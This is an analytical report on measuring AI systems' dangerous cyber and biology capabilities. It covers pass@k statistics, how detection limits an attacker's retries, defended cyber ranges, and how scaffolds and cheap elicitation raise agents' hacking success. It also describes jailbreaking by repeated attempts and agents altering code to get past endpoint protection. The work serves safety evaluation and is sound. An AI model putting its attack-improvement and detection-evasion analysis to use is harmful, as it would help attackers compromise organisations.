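| 5% | 58.4 | 59 | 585 | 5,841 |
| 1% | 298 | 299 | 2,981 | 29,808 |

These numbers apply to one task. Testing more tasks doesn't reduce them unless the tester assumes the tasks are alike. If a model failed all five runs on each of 71 challenges, the 355 failures would limit its average success rate to 0.8%, but it could still have a 45% success rate on any one challenge if it had no chance on the others.

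McFadyen and colleagues require two successes before they count a model as able to do a task, which suits comparisons between models. But a model that succeeds in 10% of attempts at a task has only an 8% chance of meeting that standard in five runs, while an attacker who uses it for 20 attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

Ten failures don't suggest that p is 26%, which is only the upper bound. A tester often has other evidence, such as how far the agent got. An agent that never gets past the third of 32 steps is probably much further from success than one that fails at the thirty-first, although the calculation treats them alike. Few testers will run a task 5,841 times, so a claim that a model can't succeed, even with many attempts, usually has to rest on this other evidence rather than on the count of failures.

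A tester can improve the estimate of pass@k by choosing which tasks get more runs. Kazdan and colleagues give each new run to the task with the fewest successes so far, and break ties by picking the task with the fewest attempts. They show mathematically that, when k is large, hard tasks should get most of the runs. For example, another run on a task that the model solves half the time barely improves the estimate of pass@100.

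### Predicting more attempts than anyone has made

Thousands of runs are expensive, so researchers have looked for a way to predict pass@k from a few. Brown and colleagues had models attempt each problem in several mathematics and programming sets up to 10,000 times. Gemma-2B, a small open-weight model, solved 0.02% of the problems in a competitive programming set with one attempt at each and 7.1% with 10,000.

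The software repair test is the closest to a cyber evaluation because each attempt was a full agent run with tools. An open-weight model solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250. At the time, the best single-attempt result by any system was 43%. These 2024 models are far weaker than current ones, but the statistical question is the same.

Brown and colleagues found that many of their curves fitted an exponentiated power law:

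average pass@k ≈ exp(−a × k^(−b))

The positive constants a and b depend on the model and the tasks. Under the formula, once most tasks are solved, each doubling of the number of attempts cuts the unsolved share by the same fraction. A curve drawn through just the two software repair figures would reach about 65% at 1,000 attempts. That estimate depends on the curve keeping its shape, and some of Brown and colleagues' own curves fitted badly.

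Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that on any single task, the chance of failing every attempt is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially and therefore much faster than a power law. They confirmed that individual tasks behave this way. The average over tasks improves more slowly because a few very hard ones remain unsolved long after the others.

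For example, if every task has a 50% success rate per attempt, ten attempts leave 0.1% of tasks unsolved. If success rates are instead spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the average is still 50%, but the share left unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 9% after ten attempts and 1% after a hundred.

More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law with exponent b only if the density of tasks with success rate p is proportional to p^(b − 1) when p is close to zero. The prediction for many attempts therefore depends almost entirely on the hardest tasks, and a small number of runs gives the least information about those tasks. With 100 runs per task, a tester can't tell a success rate of 0.1% from one of 0.001%.

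The power law doesn't always hold, either. When researchers repeatedly tried to jailbreak one Llama model (to get past its refusals), they eventually succeeded on every prompt, and the failure rate fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws may appear so often because benchmark designers deliberately include a range of difficulties, and because researchers are more interested in results that show a neat pattern. Neither explanation gives much reason to expect a power law in a set of cyberattack or biology tasks.

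#### Better forecasts and their limits

Researchers usually extrapolate pass@k by fitting a straight line to it on logarithmic axes. Kazdan and colleagues found that this works badly and sometimes predicts success rates above 100%. The fitted points all come from the same runs, so they aren't independent, and the first few attempts may follow a different slope from later ones.

They instead assume that success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. They choose the values that best fit how often attempts at each task succeeded, then calculate average pass@k from the curve. In tests on mathematics, programming and jailbreaking, they used small samples to predict results for up to 1,000 attempts and compared the predictions with 10,000 recorded attempts per problem. Their predictions were more accurate than those of the earlier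 methods.

But if each task is run only once, no fitting method can determine pass@k for more than one attempt. Suppose half the runs succeed. The model may have a 50% chance of success on every task, or it may always solve half the tasks and never solve the rest. The results look the same however many tasks there are, yet pass@2 is 75% in the first case and 50% in the second. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) uses this example to show why the average success rate isn't enough to determine pass@k.

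Singh and Singh prove that n runs per task determine average pass@k for k up to n, but in general not for any larger k, even with unlimited tasks. Adding tasks only makes the estimates for k up to n more precise. A forecast for larger k therefore needs an additional assumption, such as that success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution.

How much this matters varies a lot. Singh and Singh used four sets of Brown and colleagues' results to examine how precisely 16 runs per task could establish the failure rate after 1,000 attempts. The highest failure rate compatible with the data was 1.5 times the lowest in one case and more than 2,600 times the lowest in another. With 64 runs per task, the uncertainty fell to about 3% on the two mathematics sets with the widest ranges. These calculations assume an unlimited supply of similar tasks, so a real test would leave more uncertainty.

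They also give a simple bound that needs only the number of tasks never solved. Suppose a model makes ten runs at each of 100 tasks and never solves 60 of them. Allowing for chance in the choice of tasks, ten runs would leave between 50% and 70% of similar tasks unsolved. If the unsolved tasks are all impossible, more attempts don't help, and pass@100 could be as low as 30%. If all the tasks are equally hard, the unsolved share shrinks as fast as possible with more attempts, and pass@100 could be as high as 99.9%. The number of successes on each task would narrow this range, but someone who knows only that 60 tasks went unsolved can't say much about how many an attacker would solve with 100 attempts at each.

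### When few tasks are ever solved

Forecasts are least reliable when a model fails at nearly everything, which is also when a developer most wants to say that the model is safe. If no run succeeds, the best-fitting beta distribution puts every task's success rate at zero, so the forecast is 0% for any number of attempts, whether the tester made ten runs or ten thousand.

A single success is little help in estimating pass@k for more attempts than were run. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of ten tasks and succeeds once. It may have a 1% chance per attempt on every task, or a 10% chance per attempt on one task and none on the others. Both explanations fit the result about equally well, since the chance of exactly one success is 37% under the first and 39% under the second. But average pass@100 is 63% under the first and only 10% under the second.

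More runs would separate these cases, though some tasks remain unsolved even after a very large number of runs. Pythia, an older family of open-weight models, solved none of Brown and colleagues' competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts each. A much stronger Llama model failed every attempt at 87 of 140 problems. *When More Sampling Hurts* shows that average pass@k cannot exceed the share of tasks on which p is greater than zero, but no finite number of failures proves that p is zero.

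For most purposes, a test doesn't need to show that the success rate p is exactly zero. Ten thousand failures limit p to 0.03%, so an attacker with 100 attempts has at most a 3% chance. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* makes a related distinction between impossible tasks and tasks with a success rate so low that nobody could make enough attempts to succeed. *MOOSE-Star* (2026) found a similar pattern in scientific discovery, where a model's attempts succeeded reasonably often on average, but repeated attempts stopped solving new cases because the success rate on many of them was close to zero.

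Conversely, a model that solves nearly every task may still need far more attempts to solve the last one. In a set of 127 school mathematics problems, one problem was solved in only 13 of 10,000 attempts, while every other problem was solved in more than 20% of attempts. Singh and Singh found that the beta forecast understated the share left unsolved after 1,000 attempts by a factor of at least 85. The true share was only about 0.2%, so the error hardly affects the average. It would matter more in a dangerous capability test if the one very hard task were the one that resembled a catastrophic attack.

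### Bayesian alternatives

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing pass@k with a Bayesian method for comparing models. The method starts with a prior, which describes how likely each value of the success rate p seemed before the test, and updates it with the results. It reports an average estimate of p and a credible interval, a range that contains the true rate with a stated probability. If two models' intervals overlap, the tester shouldn't conclude that one is better.

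One study compared 11 models on four mathematics competitions, with up to 80 runs per question. On two of the competitions, its Bayesian ranking of the models settled after an average of 44 and 27 runs, while pass@k rankings needed about 70 and 49. On the other two, pass@k rankings often didn't settle at all. However, the study judged each method by whether it matched the Bayesian ranking at 80 runs, which favours the Bayesian method. With a uniform prior (every success rate equally likely), that ranking is identical to a ranking by average success rate, which is pass@1. The results are a good reason to prefer pass@1 when comparing models, but they don't show how the models would rank for an attacker with many attempts, and that ranking may be different.

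The Bayesian approach is more useful for dangerous capability tests because it never turns ten failures into a success rate of exactly zero. But the result depends heavily on the prior. After the same ten failures, the expected pass@100 is 90% with a uniform prior and about 70% with the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice that gives more weight to values near 0 and 1. It is 7.5% if the tester starts with a 50% belief that the model cannot do the task, and a uniform prior otherwise.

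Hariri and colleagues suggest that results from an older version of a model could supply a better prior, and simulations support this for ranking. This prior is riskier for safety, because the older model's failures would make a sudden improvement in the new one look less likely when the tester needs to notice it. A tester who uses a Bayesian estimate should at least show how much the estimate changes under several reasonable priors.

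Singh and Singh recommend reporting three things separately: direct estimates of pass@k for k up to the number of runs, the range of pass@k values that the results allow for larger k, and any forecast that depends on an assumed distribution. An evaluator who has made ten runs could publish pass@10 as a measurement but would have to label pass@100 as a forecast. Publishing the number of runs and successes for each task would also let readers calculate pass@k for whatever number of attempts they think an attacker can make.

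## When a real attacker can retry

A tester who wants another attempt deletes the simulated network and starts a fresh copy. A real attacker seldom gets such easy terms, so pass@k equals an attacker's chance of success in k attempts only under three conditions:

1. The attacker can tell which attempt worked.
2. A failed attempt leaves the target as it was.
3. Failures are cheap, and nobody notices them.

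Hacking usually meets the first condition, because an exploit that works gives the attacker access. It often fails the other two. A login system may lock an account after a few wrong passwords, and the owner of a crashed server may install the update that closes the hole. A failed break-in can also help the attacker by yielding a password that gives the next attempt a head start, which pass@k does not account for.

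In biology the difficulties are almost the reverse. A failed experiment doesn't warn the intended victim, and the problem stays the same between attempts. But someone following a wrong protocol may not discover the error until after weeks of laboratory work, and each attempt uses up materials.

McFadyen and colleagues call a task stateful if the agent's changes to its environment persist, such as a program it installs on a computer, and stateless if the model only answers a question. Their hacking tasks are stateful, but the changes last only until the run ends. On a real company's network, changes from one attack remain when the next begins, and the staff remember the earlier attack.

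### An attacker with one chance

If a single failure would end the operation, the attacker's chance of success is pass@1, however many runs the tester made. Such an attacker will also care how dependable the model is. Testers can measure this with the probability that all k attempts succeed, often written pass^k. For independent attempts with success rate p:

pass^k = p^k

As k grows, pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds) rises and pass^k (the chance that all k succeed) falls, so the two can give opposite impressions of the same runs. One of AISI's ranges, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. From those ten runs, the estimated pass@1 is 30%, pass@3 is 71% and pass^3 is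 under 1%. If the operators of a real plant would investigate after one failed attack, pass@1 is the relevant measure for them.

### How detection limits persistence

Most attackers fall somewhere between one chance and unlimited free retries. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability d of ending the campaign because the defenders notice it and shut the attacker out. The attacker gets another try only after a failure that nobody noticed, which happens with probability r = (1 − p)(1 − d). The chance of success within k attempts is then:

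p + pr + pr² + … + pr^(k−1) = p(1 − r^k) / (1 − r)

If defenders never notice a failure, d is zero and the formula becomes ordinary pass@k. If they notice every failure, it gives p, which is pass@1. The table shows the result for an attacker willing to make 100 attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | No failure noticed | 10% of failures noticed | 50% noticed | All noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | 34% | 10% | 5% |
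| 30% | Over 99.9% | 81% | 46% | 30% |
| 60% | Over 99.9% | 94% | 75% | 60% |

For the weakest model in the table, even mediocre monitoring removes most of the benefit of retrying. If defenders notice one failure in ten, ten attempts give a 27% chance of success, and ninety more add only about 7 percentage points. An attacker with almost no chance on each attempt would get about ten attempts on average before being caught, however large their budget. The right k for a defended target may therefore depend more on the defenders than on the attacker's budget.

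The formula is a simplification. After a first alarm, defenders usually watch more closely, so d probably rises with each failure. They may also interrupt an attempt that was about to succeed.

It also assumes that the attacker keeps going after the same target. A spy who wants one company's designs has to do that, but an extortion gang can move on to the next company. If its attempts succeed 5% of the time and it tries 100 companies once each, it can expect about five victims, even if the companies notice every failed attempt. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes measuring how well a model can repeat a task across many targets. Good monitoring by each company does little to protect the group unless the companies warn one another or the AI developer spots the misuse and closes the account. The developer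 can't do that if the gang runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

### Alarms during a single run

Even pass@1 assumes that some failures go unnoticed. A run on a cyber range can include many scans, wrong passwords and failed exploits and still count as a success. If each of an agent's 200 actions has a 1% chance of bringing in the security team, the agent has only a 13% chance of completing them all undisturbed.

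AISI tested AI agents on a copy of its own research platform, with the same detection systems as the real one. Its *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that one model chained five steps together to reach other users' data, for under £150 in tokens. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, but a more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other accounts' credentials.

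The value of d can therefore vary widely between organisations. The exercise also showed that retrying can reveal an attacker, since the advanced system detected repetition. However, it was a single case study on one platform, and the agents started with an ordinary researcher's access.

Most of AISI's published range results can't provide a value for d, because nobody on those ranges responds to an alarm. The results also don't show how quiet an agent could be if it had to be. An agent has little reason to be careful when noise has no consequences, so a noisy run is weak evidence that the same model would get caught in a real attack.

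Some testers measure stealth separately. Irregular has a set of small evasion tasks, and separate sets for network attacks and for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind included evasion among their 50 challenges and argued that tests of cyber ability often overlook it. Their model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, succeeded at 40% of the tasks on staying hidden and adapting, but only about 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. That model is far out of date, but the gap suggests that skill at breaking in is a poor guide to skill at hiding. A separate evasion score also doesn't show whether an agent can stay hidden through a long attack while carrying out the rest of it.

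### Tests with defences switched on

By December 2026, AISI had results from a harder range called Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as a simulated research company with encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and endpoint protection (software that watches each machine for malicious activity). AISI planted no weakness for the agent to find. The agent had to recover a scrambled form of the password for the research network's main administrator account.

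GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that ran to completion, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. With 95% confidence, GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is at least 78%. An attacker with a rate that high hardly needs to retry, so making retries harder protects the defender much less than it would against an attacker using a weaker model.

The defences had important gaps, though. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team or AI system to respond to incidents. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they still had no passwords. The results therefore show that the newest models can get past stronger technical barriers, but they provide very little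 evidence about detection.

Endpoint protection without a security team may even help an agent that can retry. If the software blocks a malicious program and nobody follows up, the agent learns that this version failed and can try a different one. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tests AI systems on realistic attack tasks, reports that leading systems could already alter their malicious code to get past endpoint protection.

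Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace any detection or security team". Run times give some idea of an agent's ability to outpace a team, which is a separate skill from hiding. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. If a security team needed six hours to recognise an alarm and cut off the affected machines, the fastest run would finish before the team could act. The team would stop the median run only if the agent set off the alarm within about the first nine hours.

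*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing active defence. The researchers ran an attacking agent on the same simulated networks with and without AI defenders, which could close weaknesses, watch for intruders and respond during the attack. They compared three arrangements: one defender at a key point in the network, one on every machine, and one with full control of all the machines.

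| Simulated network | Without defenders | With defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | Attacker captured every flag | None, under the best defence |
| 30 machines | Attacker captured every flag | None, under the best defence |
| Military intelligence exercise | All 16 machines compromised | None |
| Company network | 11 of 13 machines compromised | 45% fewer, and progress about three times slower |

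These effects are large, but they don't measure detection alone, because the defenders also closed holes. That lowers p as well as raising d, and the comparison can't separate the two. On the 6-machine and 30-machine networks, every session ended after 60 minutes, so a slower attacker might still have got in. The authors work for companies that supply the agents and some of the simulated networks, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

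Detection reduces an attacker's number of attempts only if the defender's response works. On the company network, a smaller defending model noticed the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 did, but it didn't change the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out. The attacker compromised 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

### What correctness feedback adds

A model can retry more easily within a single run if it can submit more than once and is told whether each submission is correct. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much a model's success rate rose between its first submission and the end of the run, with and without that feedback. They also compared using a fixed token budget on one long run with splitting it among up to ten shorter, independent runs. The table gives the average gains in percentage points.

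| Benchmark | Setting | Resubmitting without feedback | Resubmitting with feedback | Ten short runs instead of one long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Stateless | 9.3 | 25.2 | 18.9 |
| HealthBench | Stateless | 12.7 | 15.7 | 28.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Stateful | 12.7 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| TerminalBench | Stateful | 8.4 | 12.4 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | Stateful | 5.3 | 7.5 | 2.8 |

Feedback helped by far the most on Humanity's Last Exam, where it raised the gain from 9.3 points to 25.2. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions, so the models couldn't work through a list of options. Feedback also clearly improved results on SWE-Bench Pro. On the other three benchmarks, its effect on eventual success was too small to distinguish from chance.

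Feedback seems to help mainly by keeping a model searching. Without feedback, little prompts a model to drop a wrong answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, 98% of the runs without feedback ended because the model kept repeating the same answer, and 2% because it ran out of tokens. Models there needed 12 or 13 submissions to get 90% of the available gain, compared with three or four on SWE-Bench Pro.

Even the 9.3 points overstate what an attacker would get, because a run still counts as a success if the model submitted a right answer and later replaced it. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or only the last submission, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro.

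McFadyen and colleagues consider correctness feedback most realistic where the answer can be checked outside the model, for example by running a piece of code. Much of hacking allows such checks. Their cyber runs all included feedback on whether the model had completed the task, so the study can't show how much that feedback helped in hacking.

Cyber tests can still make feedback less risky to get than it would be in a real attack. A tester's software confirms a flag at no risk, whereas an attacker who has stolen what may be an administrator's password has to log in with it to find out. That login can leave a record or set off an alarm, much like the repeated credential attempts on AISI's platform. A cyber test that reveals correctness therefore usually gives information that a real attacker could also get, but leaves out the risk of being detected while getting it.

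An attacker working on an open question in biology would normally have no way to get this kind of signal that an answer is right. If a test told the model when it was right, the score would include the effect of help from someone who already knows the answer. On the expert questions in Humanity's Last Exam, telling the model when it was right nearly tripled the gain from resubmitting.

### One long run or several short ones

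Splitting the budget across several runs helped a lot on the two stateless benchmarks but only a little on the three stateful ones. A model can answer a question in a few thousand tokens, so a tenth of a large budget is still enough, whereas an agent repairing software has to do a lot of work before it has anything to submit. Ten runs overtook a single run at a total budget of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only somewhere between 23 million and 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro.

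The comparison didn't include the cyber tasks, but the 30-million-token minimum for The Last Ones supports the same conclusion. If a tester split 100 million tokens into ten equal runs, each run would stop at 10 million, and the tester would record a pass@10 of zero for a model that can finish the attack in one long run.

A human attacker may not be able to use the gains from repeated short runs on the tasks where those gains are largest. Ten runs raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but an attacker who can't tell which of the ten answers is right doesn't get the extra 18.9 points. In software repair, the user can check the result, but the gain was only 2.8 points.

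On all five benchmarks, newer models also gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. The size of the trend is uncertain because the comparison used only six models and, on FrontierMath, only 12 problems. If the trend extends to hacking, an attacker with only one opportunity will be at less and less of a disadvantage compared with one who can retry, because the newest models do well in a single long run.

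The risk of detection makes it harder for an attacker to choose between several short attacks and one long one. Short attacks require repeated break-ins, each with its own noisy search of the network, while a long attack keeps the intruder inside for longer. A test that measures only tokens doesn't capture this difference in risk.

### Attempt counts in biology tests

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, has compared how eight developers bring out their models' abilities in tests. According to the comparison, Anthropic reported pass@5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on long-form virology tasks, OpenAI reported pass@12 for GPT-5 on hacking challenges and cyber ranges, and Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50 attempts in cyber tests. The comparison lists no elicitation methods for the other five developers. These models all date from 2025, and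 the developers may have changed their methods since.

The comparison gives no reason for choosing five attempts in virology. It lists pass@5, alongside longer reasoning, as an example of adjusting the compute a model may use. This suggests the number reflects how hard the tester tried to bring out the model's ability rather than an estimate of how many protocols a real person could test. Pass@5 is a reasonable measure of whether the model can produce a right answer at all, but it is misleading if read as an attacker's chance of success.

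Suppose a model gives a correct protocol 20% of the time. Its pass@5 is 67%. Someone who collects five answers and can't tell which are correct still has only a 20% chance of picking a correct one. To raise that chance to 67%, they would have to be prepared to try all five in a laboratory, which could take 20 weeks at four weeks per try. If they can carry out a correct protocol successfully only half the time, their chance of succeeding within five tries falls from 67% to 41%. They also can't be sure after a failure whether the protocol or their own technique was at fault, so they may throw away a correct protocol.

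Scientific training would improve these odds, because an expert might reject some bad answers before starting laboratory work. A tester could represent part of that skill by having a model choose the best of its five answers and scoring only that one. In a small pilot outside biology, McFadyen and colleagues found that a model choosing this way could recover much of the difference on some benchmarks. That result is more encouraging than Brown and colleagues' older results in mathematics.

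A project that depends on several answers in a row is harder still. If it needs five separate answers, each with an 80% chance of being right, and nobody can check any of them until the end, the chance that all five are right is 33%. The same model's pass@5 on any one of those questions would be above 99.9%.

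## Scaffolds and engineering effort

An attacker can buy more tokens and attempts for the agent they already have, but a better scaffold has to come from someone who knows how to build one or has already built one and put it online.

### What a scaffold adds

Scaffolds differ in the tools they offer, how they organise the work, how much of the earlier record they keep, and whether they choose among several possible actions. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes two that METR uses for most of its tests, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is little more than the basic working loop. In Triframe, before every action, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several more propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the highest-rated proposal.

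Some of these features use tokens every time the agent runs, while others require labour only once. METR (2024) built a scaffold that generated eight possible actions at each step and used a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to choose one. The agent used about twice as many tokens per step as one without the second model, and people had to produce the ratings before it could run.

Much of the engineering work is finding out why runs fail. When METR tested commercial scaffolds in 2026, it looked for tasks on which they did unusually badly and read the transcripts. In some cases METR's scoring software had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. In others the agent made the mistake. On one task that limited the number of queries, Claude Opus 4.5 used most of them in a script that didn't print the results. A larger token budget wouldn't have fixed either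 problem. In a hacking test, the person reading the transcripts also needs to know enough about hacking to see where the agent went wrong.

### What $36 of computing bought

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) asked how far an attacker could improve a hacking agent with eight hours on an H100, the $36 budget in the Princeton article. The agent got no help from experts or stronger models, and could learn only from its own runs and from being told when it had found the flag. They put Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, into an existing academic scaffold and compared five ways to improve the agent.

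| Improvement | When the attacker pays for it | What eight hours buys | Usable with only one chance at the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attempts | During the attack | Up to 33 attempts of 20 turns | No |
| Longer runs | During the attack | 40 turns, the useful maximum, for about 2.5 hours | Yes |
| New instructions after each failure | During the attack | Up to 15 rounds | No |
| Retraining on the agent's own successes | Beforehand | One round, for about 7 hours | Yes |
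| A redesigned workflow | Beforehand | About three redesigns | Yes |

The original agent solved an average of 58% of the test tasks, which came from a set of hacking challenges called InterCode CTF, with a single attempt of up to 20 turns. The best improvement raised that figure by more than 40%, to at least 81%, or about eight more of the 36 tasks. The budget apparently covered the whole test set, so it came to about a dollar a task.

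The agent did best when the model read the record of each failed run and wrote itself new instructions for the next one. This worked better than plain repetition, even though it used more compute per round and so left fewer attempts. More attempts and longer runs also helped considerably, but the agent sometimes got stuck repeating the same command, and extra turns didn't fix this. Redesigning the workflow raised the success rate of single attempts, though progress was erratic because the model had only an average score on practice tasks to guide it.

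Part of the 40% gain comes from retrying and would have appeared without any engineering. The 58% is a pass@1 score, whereas the agent with new instructions had up to 15 tries at each task. An attacker can get the full gain against a program copied to their own computer. Against a live target that doesn't allow retries, the attacker keeps only the improvements that work within one run. Wei and colleagues point out that such an attacker has to improve the agent as much as possible beforehand, on other data. Defences that prevent retrying may therefore lead a capable attacker to spend more on preparation.

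InterCode is a small, easy test. Its tasks come from a competition for high-school students, and the test set has only 36 of them, so each is worth nearly 3 percentage points. More attempts and longer runs also helped on two other benchmarks, but the researchers compared all five improvements only on InterCode. They also used a single model that was much weaker than today's best, and a weak model has more room to improve. However, their methods were simple, and a real attacker could give the agent a web browser or correct its mistakes by hand, so 40% isn't an upper limit. The $36 covers only the chips, not the time the researchers spent designing the improvements.

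### How large the elicitation gap is

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a tester gets with little effort and the score the same model can reach with more. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for such differences, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer trains a model with an amount of compute C, and a better scaffold raises its score on a benchmark from 40% to 55%. If a model without that scaffold would need training compute C′ to reach 55%, then:

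compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

If C′ is five times C, the scaffold is worth as much on that benchmark as a fivefold increase in training compute.

Davidson and colleagues mostly inferred minimum gains from published results and ran no experiments of their own. For example, Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those questions was more than 20. Most techniques in the survey had gains above 5. An agent scaffold called LATS had a gain of more than 10 on a programming benchmark, but it used about 80 times as much compute per problem.

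These comparisons make engineering look much cheaper than training. The survey cites an estimate of around $50 million for GPT-4's training compute, so a fivefold increase would cost another $200 million, which few organisations could afford, while many more people can write a scaffold. But a calculator helps with arithmetic, while more training helps with nearly everything, so the two are equivalent only on the benchmark used for the comparison. The survey also doesn't estimate human labour. A technique that took a year to develop can therefore look as cheap as one that took an afternoon, so the compute-equivalent gain is a poor measure of the skill an attacker needs.

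The figures are also getting old. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, still mentions gains equivalent to five to twenty times more training compute, the range usually quoted from the 2023 survey. Since that survey, developers have built many of the techniques it covered into their models, so an attacker can't gain from those techniques again.

METR's 2024 experiments measured the developer's contribution separately from the tester's. METR ran successive versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks with the same basic scaffold, and OpenAI's further training raised the success rate from about 5% to 30%. METR then improved the prompts and tools and added the model that chose among eight actions, which raised the rate to 38%, an increase that could be due to chance. METR tentatively concluded that outsiders can't easily make a model much more capable once its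 developer has trained it competently to act as an agent. However, it classed only two of the tasks as cybersecurity. It also suggested that developers may have done less to optimise dangerous skills, which would leave outsiders more room to improve them.

Some outsiders have gained far more than 8 points in hacking. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) gives two examples. Meta had reported success rates of 5% on buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw, and 24% on more advanced memory flaws. Google's Project Zero made straightforward changes to the agent and reported 100% and 76%. On InterCode, published results with GPT-4o had reached 40%, and Petrov and Volkov's own organisation, Palisade Research, raised this to 92% in five weeks. Petrov and Volkov chose these examples to show that tests can badly underestimate models, so they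 are weak evidence of the size of a typical gap.

The gap can also be large in ordinary software work. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on general assistant tasks, cites a result in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of software repairs with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. This 29-point difference and METR's 8-point difference come from different tasks and starting scaffolds, so neither can be used as a standard correction for under-elicited tests.

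### How to count the effort

Few evaluations report how many hours went into a scaffold. Petrov and Volkov obtained some figures in March 2025, when they ran AI tracks at two hacking competitions that were also open to human teams.

| Agent | Work behind it | First competition (20 challenges) | Second competition (62 challenges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | About 500 developer-hours | 19 | 20 |
| Imperturbable | 17 developer-hours, starting from existing tools | 19 | Did not enter |
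| Palisade's Claude Code | Off-the-shelf tool with a prompt for hacking challenges | 19 | 5 |
| Palisade's React&Plan | Design from the InterCode project | 14 | 2 |

Five hundred hours is about twelve working weeks for one person, and 17 hours is about two days. The first competition was too easy to show how much the extra weeks of work had helped. In the second, about two-thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with an external machine, which Palisade hadn't designed its set-up to do. But about 20 challenges didn't require this, and Palisade's Claude Code solved only five in total, so this limitation may not explain the whole difference. The teams also designed their agents independently, so CAI's advantage may not be due to the hours alone.

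Engineering work on a scaffold can lose its value quickly. React&Plan's design came from the project that had reached 92% on InterCode, but a few months later React&Plan did worse in both competitions than a commercial tool with a suitable prompt.

The number of hours means little unless the tester states which tasks the team worked on. If engineers spend five weeks adjusting a scaffold to the test tasks, it may do well only on those tasks. Testers therefore tune on one set of tasks and measure on another. Wei and colleagues practised on 54 InterCode tasks and kept 36 for the final test, and METR used none of its 195 tasks during development. AISI asks its researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study and prevent test data from leaking into development. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science,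 includes elicitation experiments among the steps of an automated evaluation.

An attacker doesn't have to keep practice tasks separate from test tasks. Someone targeting one particular system can tune the agent on it directly if it tolerates failed attempts, or on a copy if they can make a good enough one. A score on unseen tasks may therefore understate the threat from an attacker who has time to rehearse.

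The staff's expertise also matters, because a week's work by an experienced penetration tester can't stand in for a week's work by a novice. An evaluator could make the effort easier to interpret by recording, for instance, that two security engineers spent five weeks on a public scaffold and tuned it on 54 separate tasks.

A scaffold can also supply expertise that the model lacks. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) distinguishes tasks where an agent must discover a method from tasks where a detailed scaffold provides the method and the agent carries it out. It recommends reporting results at several levels, from an open instruction to a scripted pipeline. In a hacking test, the open instruction would represent a beginner who knows only their goal, and the scripted pipeline an expert who has already planned the attack.

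### Public scaffolds as a free resource

An attacker doesn't have to repeat work that someone else has published. CAI's makers described its design in a paper and called it open in the title, so later users can build on their 500 hours of work. The individual who entered Imperturbable adapted Claude Code and EnIGMA, an academic hacking agent, and matched CAI's score in the first competition with two days' work.

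The effort that matters in an attacker profile is therefore the work an attacker would add to the best scaffold they can download. If a tester's scaffold is worse than the public ones, the result understates what even a fairly unskilled attacker could do, however many weeks the tester spent building the scaffold.

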